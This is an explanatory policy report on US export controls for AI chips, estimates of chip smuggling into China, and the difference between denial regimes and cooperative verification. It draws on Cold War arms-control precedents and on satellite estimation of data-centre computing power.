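# Technology denial and cooperative verification in arms control and AI

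## What separates refusing a technology from inspecting its use

Technology denial and cooperative verification are two ways for states to limit a dangerous technology. Under denial, a state refuses to supply the technology to a rival and tries to stop others from supplying it. Under cooperative verification, states agree on limits and let each other check compliance. States have long used both in arms control, and governments and researchers now apply or propose them for artificial intelligence.

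Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders ten thousand American AI chips. The seller applies to the US Department of Commerce for an export licence, the department refuses, and the chips stay in the United States. Nobody visits the Chinese company or asks it to promise anything. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,000. Those figures, from a committee of the US House of Representatives, don't show how many of the remaining chips the department refused to license.

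Suppose instead that the United States and China each promise to train no AI model above a certain size. Each country's inspectors visit a data centre in the other, where they count the chips, install cameras and compare what they find with what the host declared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement along these lines, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Official cooperation is far more modest. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Talks a few days earlier did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

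The refused licence is part of a *denial regime*, a set of rules by which suppliers withhold a technology from chosen countries or users, with or without their agreement. The exchange of inspectors is a form of *cooperative verification*, which means checking compliance with a commitment through access and information that the inspected party has agreed to give. In *unilateral monitoring*, a state gathers information about another without its permission or help, for instance by satellite or through spies. It can support a denial regime or an agreement, or stand alone.

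Governments have different aims when they deny a technology to a rival. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two senior members of Congress say of American chip controls that the country "needs to secure our lead over the Chinese Communist Party". Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* describes objectives that range from permanent denial to a short delay meant to bring the other country to the bargaining table. The aim determines what counts as success. If a rival builds its own version after three years, permanent denial has failed, but three years may have been enough for a government that wanted time to negotiate.

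Cooperative verification aims to make restraint safe, whereas unilateral monitoring aims only to find out what the other side is doing. Two states may both prefer that neither builds some dangerous system, yet each may build it for fear of being the only one that holds back. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two parties who fail to cooperate although both would gain from it. A deal becomes worth signing if each state can detect the other's cheating in time to respond. The paper calls the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and whoever assesses the evidence the Verifier. In a mutual agreement every state plays both roles, so each has a reason to help the inspectors and a reason to keep secrets from them.

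### Why chips are the object of control

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that developers use to train and run AI models. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands, with the power, cooling and networking they need. Developers produce a model through a long computation called a training run. *Compute* is the general word for calculating capacity, which can be measured in chips, chip-hours or total operations. Ten thousand chips running for a hundred days supply 24 million chip-hours.

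In mid-2025, creating the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total, according to Harack and colleagues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "large-scale" use at thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Activity of that size is hard to carry on without buying a lot of equipment, so people who want to control AI usually start with the hardware. Anyone who has the other main ingredients, data and algorithms, can copy them, but chips are physical objects that a government can stop at a border and an inspector can count.

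Controlling hardware is less effective once a model exists. Harack and colleagues point out that if a developer publishes a large model, others can modify it and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware for only thousands of dollars. They also warn that the most powerful consumer graphics processors come close to specialised AI chips in capability, which makes it hard to define which chips a rule about "AI chips" should cover. The same chip can also serve civilian or military purposes, so a country-wide export ban affects harmless users along with the military ones it is meant for, as Baker and colleagues note.

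Denial and inspection schemes deal with the same objects and sometimes use the same instruments, so they are easy to confuse.

### Four questions for sorting a scheme

Four questions help to tell them apart. The table gives the answers for the plain cases.

| | Denial regime | Unilateral monitoring | Cooperative verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent does it need? | The suppliers' | Nobody's | The inspected party's |
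| Whose rule or promise is under test? | The supplier state's own export rules | Any rule, or none | A commitment that binds the inspected party |
| Who receives the information? | The supplier state and its exporters | The watching state | The other parties, or an inspectorate they share |
| What follows if someone refuses access? | No licence, or no further sales | Nobody requested access | Suspicion of a violation, and whatever the agreement prescribes |

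The arms-control tradition is strict about consent. Under the United Nations principles of verification, as set out in a presentation by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), only the parties to an agreement, or an organisation acting with their "explicit consent", may verify compliance. The legal consequence, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), is that a verification system cannot legally verify compliance by states that have chosen to stay outside the treaty. States can, however, agree to a limit without agreeing to cooperative checks. Harack and colleagues mention the naval agreements of the early twentieth century, whose parties did without cooperative verification and could leave the checking to their own observers, because they thought nobody could hide a naval build-up.

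A government can also change its own export rules without the consent of the countries they affect. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo, and to require licences for five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). But if a Chinese firm obtains chips in breach of the rule, Washington can only penalise the firm and its suppliers under American law. It cannot accuse the Chinese government of breaking an agreement, because China never agreed to the rule.

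Through export checks, an exporter or an American official learns where a chip is, but the buyer's government learns nothing about American chips in return. Treaty negotiators, by contrast, usually work under what UNIDIR calls a rule of reciprocity. Each party wants to see as much as possible of the others' affairs, but can do so only by accepting equal intrusion into its own.

Under a treaty, a state's refusal to admit inspectors can be evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues observe that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define the refusal as a breach of procedure. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) likewise warned that partial or reluctant participation might raise suspicion. Both inferences depend on the state having promised access. A state that never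 made that promise may simply dislike having foreign officials in its data centres, so its refusal is much weaker evidence. The exporting state can still respond by withholding the next shipment, although the chips it has already delivered will go on working.

### Two meanings of "verification"

Writers on AI policy use the word "verification" for checks on both technology denial and cooperative agreements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, "whether export controls have been violated". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a tool or procedure that makes one party more confident that another is following "the agreed-upon rules".

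Both definitions are about detecting violations, and the tools overlap. Avellar, like Scher and Thiergart, discusses estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer signals from servers at known places. An engineer might build the same system for either purpose. The main difference is that Scher and Thiergart's definition requires the rule to be "agreed-upon", while Avellar's doesn't, because the United States can write and enforce an export control without the agreement of the country it targets. In Avellar's scheme, the American export-control agency, the exporting company or an independent auditor accredited by the agency would do the checking, and none of them answers to the buyer's government.

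Avellar's usage has some precedent. The UN panel of 2007 found that the concept of verification had broadened since 1995, and it discussed export licensing and authenticated end-user certificates as part of that change. But the panel had in mind the duty of exporting states to prevent illicit transfers of controlled goods, and such certificates help to show whether states are fulfilling that duty. This differs considerably from checking on a foreign buyer under a rule that the buyer's government never accepted. Harack and colleagues broaden the term in another way, using "unilateral verification" for work by satellites and intelligence agencies that this report calls unilateral monitoring.

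*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, uses "verification" to mean gaining confidence that other countries are upholding shared commitments. A Chinese official who has that meaning in mind and then sees a proposal to "verify" exported chips could reasonably expect something in return, even though a plain export control would offer nothing.

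Avellar does link the two, since methods that agencies test on exports could later be used to monitor an international agreement. This seems plausible technically, because a location estimate is equally accurate no matter who requests it. It is less clear that a rival would accept a device as neutral if it was first used to police that rival's purchases.

### Degrees of consent

Consent isn't all or nothing, and the plainest way to gauge it is to ask what a party would lose by saying no.

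When states agree voluntarily to inspect each other, a state that declines forgoes both the other side's restraint and access to its facilities, which leaves it where it was before the negotiation. UNIDIR describes the bargaining as a trade-off for each government between the checks it wants on others and the checks it will accept at home. Great powers always negotiate under some pressure, but each can refuse a deal and each has something to offer.

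Consent can also be a condition of a purchase. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a route for licensed sales to China of the H200, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China* (2026), an applicant had to show, among other things, that the Chinese purchaser had adopted export compliance procedures, including screening its own customers. The purchaser could refuse, but would then not get the chips. Its consent is real, but it comes from a company and doesn't bind the Chinese government. It also depends on there being a sale. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had given up these sales, which leaves it little to offer in return for a buyer's cooperation.

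In the most coercive cases, a state lets inspectors in because it fears the consequences of refusing. The UN Security Council can require a state to disarm and accept inspections to verify it, and can back these demands with sanctions or military force. It used this authority to set up two inspection bodies for Iraq, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and its successor UNMOVIC. Their inspectors worked on the ground, as treaty inspectors do, but Iraq's obligation came from the Council, and Iraq gained no right to inspect other states.

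Many proposals for AI chips fall along this range. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use exported chips, it might meet its security aims without banning sales to whole countries, and American companies might earn more. Suppose a chip sold to China carries a device that reports on its use. If Washington alone decides which uses to permit and alone reads the reports, the buyer has accepted a condition of sale within a denial regime. If the two governments have negotiated the permitted uses, and Chinese inspectors may examine the device and check American chips in the same way, the same hardware serves cooperative verification.

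## How export denial works

Most export denial works by legally requiring companies to get their government's permission before they ship certain goods abroad. The American system matters most for AI chips. Almost every part of it has applied to the Nvidia H200, whose sale to China the US government reopened in January 2026.

### One chip's path through the system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, keeps a list of goods, software and know-how that need a licence for particular destinations. The list defines controlled AI chips by performance instead of product name, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls by renaming a chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An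 H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, well inside the controlled range.

BIS and other agencies judge each licence application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review has no default answer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits, but its newer B200 does not, so applications to export the B200 to China still face a presumption of denial.

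Much of the evidence the seller must supply with its application concerns American customers. The seller must certify that the export won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a model to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims. Only a few conditions deal with what happens after delivery. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, certify that the sale breaks no rule on military use, and list any remote users from eight places that include China, Russia and Iran.

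BIS also keeps a blacklist of buyers, the Entity List, and American companies need a licence to sell controlled technology to anyone on it. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), the second Trump administration added eighty Chinese firms in its first few months. A listed company can evade the controls by closing and reopening under another name. American officials estimate that a Chinese or Russian buyer needs only days to set up a shell company, while investigators may need years to find it.

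Factories outside the United States make most AI chips, but BIS can still control where those chips go through the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. For example, a factory in Taiwan that uses American design software to make an advanced chip needs BIS's permission to send it to a Chinese buyer. The rule has a wide reach because hardly any factory can make chips without some American tool or software.

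An exporter who deliberately breaks these rules can go to prison for up to twenty years. The US government has less power over a foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States, and the usual penalty for such a company is to deny it further exports. The first Trump administration, for example, stopped the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American products after it violated American sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

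### The law, and who learns what

The legal basis for American export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It gives the president authority, with no expiry date, over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The previous law lapsed in 2001, and presidents relied on emergency powers until 2018. The 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first, which is why the H200 rule could take effect on the day BIS published it.

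Supplier countries coordinate because a refusal achieves little if the buyer can buy from another country. Their main forum for weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has forty-two participating countries. Participants keep a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each country decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The list includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, but Lind and Mastanduno point out that no participant is obliged to withhold them from anyone. Wassenaar names no target country. Russia takes part but China does not, so China has no say over the list and no right to object when a participant refuses a sale.

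Information in this system flows to the supplying country. BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas end-use checks, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). China's government can read the published rules and the Entity List, but not the intelligence behind a listing or a refused licence.

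Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers can advertise them fairly openly. An American investigator can trace a missing server to the Chinese border, but nobody in China is obliged to answer the investigator's questions.

### American controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia offered slightly weaker versions of its chips, the A800 and H800, and Chinese firms stockpiled them. A year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the thresholds and extended the licensing requirement to forty-three more countries, to keep chips from reaching China through them. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth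 memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, which Chinese firms had been free to buy in huge volumes until then.

The second Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China reportedly relaxed its own controls on critical minerals in exchange. Lind and Mastanduno argue that a government that trades away its controls for other benefits gives up some of the military advantage the controls were meant to protect. After the US allowed sales again, China restricted imports of the H20.

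Much the same happened on a larger scale with the H200. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced he would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, and the January rule put this into practice. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

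Few chips moved, however. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The House committee's records list the 879,000 chips that the department approved by May as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. This is partly because China now licenses these imports case by case. Chinese buyers' American licences are thought to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those chips must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.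 Because Beijing is turning away some American chips, a low count of them in China is weak evidence that American denial is working.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from using remote computing to avoid the limits on physical shipments. Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargo. The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, compared with the tens of thousands of chips used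 for the largest models. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have ninety days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration never enforced. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. As of December 2026, an American company that applies to sell H200s to China might be approved, but would probably be refused for anything more powerful. It also needs a licence to supply data centres that rent chips to Chinese firms on any significant scale. The November rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until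 19 January 2027.

### How many chips get through

One test of a denial regime is whether it keeps all of the denied technology from the target. Another is whether the target gets less of it, or gets it later or at greater cost, than it otherwise would. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. The AI chip controls have plainly failed the first test. Feldgoise told Tavenner that completely preventing smuggling would be impossible, and that enforcement aims to find and break up the large rings.

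Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Two published estimates come close to that number, but one counts chips of all kinds and the other counts *H100-equivalents*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak speed on eight-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI compares its estimate with two earlier ones, one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and one by Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk. The brackets show 90% ranges.

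| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates aren't independent, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of their method. To produce that figure, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

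Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that total for false reports, chips that never arrived, and undiscovered cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume a dealer might sell. The supply-chain method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer method about 700,000. These estimates agree fairly well, but most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

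*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, based largely on private data. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending there. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a gap appears whenever servers travel through a third country. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI servers from the average price of those passing through Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000. This is good evidence of a large indirect trade, but it can't show how much of that trade was illegal.

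In the largest prosecution for diversion, American prosecutors in 2026 charged several people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. They allege that the defendants sold the servers to a front company that couldn't have housed them all, and that brokers moved most of them on to China. Prosecutors give a value only for the servers they say arrived in China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. The front company was reportedly a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that its purchases would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

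Other cases are less clear. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The dispute matters for the estimates because those 50,000 chips account for more than a third of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, although Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

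Cases like these have led members of Congress to propose the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. But the controls may still have an effect even when many chips are smuggled. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute, and Chinese buyers got them through middlemen, often at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

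### What the Cold War embargo achieved

The longest test of denial against a great power was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Through this arrangement, which was never a treaty, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 until they disbanded it in 1994. Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from its history.

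CoCom's list of restricted goods tended to grow. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some of its units used trucks from a factory that Western companies had helped to equip. American politicians were outraged, although US officials had earlier judged the equipment harmless. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reasons to cheat.

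The Soviet Union also obtained much of what it wanted. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were working to steal technology, and some Western companies sold it. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track. Toshiba had refused such requests before, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. CoCom governments also granted each other thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The American firm Bryant Grinder used one to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

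Enforcement damaged alliances too. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies that had Soviet contracts. European governments told their firms to carry out the contracts anyway.

The best reply to all this is evidence that Lind and Mastanduno report. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own program, but later figures are also consistent with a real delay. Using a Soviet defector's documents, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics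 from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That was a heavy loss, but the United States was still at least four years ahead after a decade of massive espionage.

Lind and Mastanduno grant that the controls may have helped, but they give more weight to the Soviet economy's failure to use what it acquired. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to experiment. Those at one chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

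China does not have this handicap. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has made advanced chips with older lithography machines, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones while using fewer and weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation. This seems doubtful, because American developers can copy a method that saves computing power and apply it to a larger stock of chips.

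There is also evidence that the controls have hindered China considerably. An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimates that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s, and SMIC gets fewer usable chips from its production lines than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Epoch AI concludes that controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips on a massive scale, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. On balance, the controls seem to have slowed China down, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody knows what Chinese firms would have bought and built without them.

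### When the target can build its own

Denial is even less effective when the target no longer needs a supplier. The usual example is the gas centrifuge, which separates out the form of uranium used in nuclear weapons. As early as 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the US Secretary of State and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission set out to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, together with the West European allies who were also developing the machines.

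Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that supply controls of this kind can no longer prevent proliferation. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that suppliers could withhold. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had done so with very modest technical and human resources, and access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports that he also found that today's non-proliferation policies wouldn't have stopped past programmes.

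Kemp's explanation is that the technology for making nuclear weapons has not advanced, while the industrial skills of ordinary states have kept improving. A secret centrifuge programme is also extremely hard to detect, so suppliers may not even know that denial has failed. Kemp wants governments to focus more on why states seek nuclear weapons.

Export denial can still keep a rival behind in AI chips. The best chips improve every year or two, so a country that learns to make last year's chip is still behind, and making them takes lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Whether keeping a rival behind is enough depends on what the supplier fears. If Washington mainly wants to keep a lead, denial can keep helping as long as the best chips keep improving. If it fears a particular capability, such as a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, the computing needed for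 that won't rise just because American chips get better, and a rival whose own chips are improving will eventually have enough. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology for decades, as Lind and Mastanduno point out, but remained a dangerous military opponent.

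## Monitoring another state without its permission

A government that refuses to sell chips to a rival still wants to know what the rival has managed to buy or build, and one considering an agreement wants to know whether it could catch the other side cheating. Both can learn a good deal without the other state's permission.

Satellite photographs show buildings, vehicles and construction work, and infrared sensors show heat, but neither shows what is under a roof. Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and electronic emissions, can sometimes provide that information, and Scher and Thiergart suggest directing it at AI developers, data centres and chip producers. An intercepted message might reveal that a company is training a bigger model than it admits. But encryption defeats a lot of interception, and a government that publishes what it overheard risks losing the source.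 Spies and employees who leak can explain what a building is for, though each knows only some of the facts and some may lie. Open records, such as building permits, company reports and customs data, are easy to collect, but their accuracy depends on the people who write them.

Analysts get the most from these sources by comparing them. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Analysts relying on the press release alone would not have noticed this discrepancy, though Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

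### The promise not to hide

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article XII required each party to check the other's compliance using the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", and neither side had a right to send inspectors. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, though the treaty doesn't define the phrase or mention satellites. Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through "deliberate concealment measures".

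Many of the ABM Treaty's limits could be checked in satellite photographs. Each side could have no more than a hundred launchers in a permitted area, and analysts could count the launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. Other rules, such as the ban on testing ordinary missiles "in an ABM mode", were harder to check from orbit.

If Soviet troops had stretched camouflage netting over a new missile-defence site in 1971, American analysts would have been suspicious, but the Soviet Union would have broken no promise. Once the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force, netting put up to block the satellites' view would have been a breach, even if the launchers beneath it were within the permitted number. The United States could have been using the same satellite in both cases, but the treaty had changed the Soviet Union's obligations.

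| | Satellite used for intelligence alone | Same satellite used under an Article XII clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent does it need? | Nobody's | Nobody's for the watching, but the observed state has agreed to the limits and to leave the view clear |
| Whose rule or promise is under test? | Any rule, or none | The observed state's treaty commitment |
| Who receives the information? | The watching state | The watching state, which can raise it with the other party in a joint commission |
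| What follows if someone refuses access? | Nobody requested access, and hiding breaks no promise | Interference or deliberate concealment is itself a breach |

The arrangement falls between ordinary intelligence gathering and inspection. The observed state admits no inspectors to its sites, but it agrees not to obstruct the monitoring. Article XIII also created a commission where the parties could answer suspicions, discuss ambiguous situations and unintended interference, and volunteer information.

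The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but the idea of promising not to interfere with monitoring has lasted. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that states could strengthen satellite monitoring of AI with such promises, like those in START, a later nuclear arms treaty.

### Measuring a data centre from above

AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centres need large cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a data centre's power from pictures of that equipment. Analysts first identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure their fans. They then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From that they work out the site's IT power, meaning the electricity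 available to the computing equipment.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where it had other reference values, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of them. These comparisons slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

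Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300 megawatts. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) fills gaps in American power data with a model based on floor area and local climate instead of cooling equipment.

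The method also works on sites whose owners haven't invited scrutiny. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearance in October 2023. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI judged that it wasn't yet running at full capacity. By May the images showed cars parked in front and coloured streaks from moving fans. In August Epoch AI estimated the campus's IT power at 170 MW. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concludes that the campus has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

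The Federation of American Scientists thinks ordinary satellite photographs are better for tracking construction than for following activity at a finished site. The Horinger study suggests this is a little too pessimistic, since fans and vapour show whether a building is running, though not how hard.

### From power to chips

An analyst can estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power needed for each chip. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW, or 1,300 watts each. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to about 1,480 watts. If Horinger ran on smuggled H100s, its 170 MW would power about 115,000 of them.

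Epoch AI believes the site actually uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, which do less computing per watt. On that assumption, it estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents. The table applies the factor of 1.4 to the power estimate in both directions.

| IT power | If the chips are H100s | If they are Huawei chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 121 MW (low) | 82,000 | 58,000 |
| 170 MW (central) | 115,000 | 81,000 |
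| 238 MW (high) | 161,000 | 113,000 |

An observer who didn't know which chips were inside would have to allow for anything from 58,000 to 161,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a threefold range. Chips more efficient than the H100 would raise the top of the range. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying at the time.

Even an exact chip count would not show whether Horinger had carried out a prohibited training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. With 81,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of their peak speed, Horinger would need about five hours to reach the lowest limit and about seven months to reach the highest. The power estimate therefore shows which violations are possible, but the same chips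 could be used for those seven months to answer customers' questions, and neither a satellite image nor a monthly electricity total would reveal the difference.

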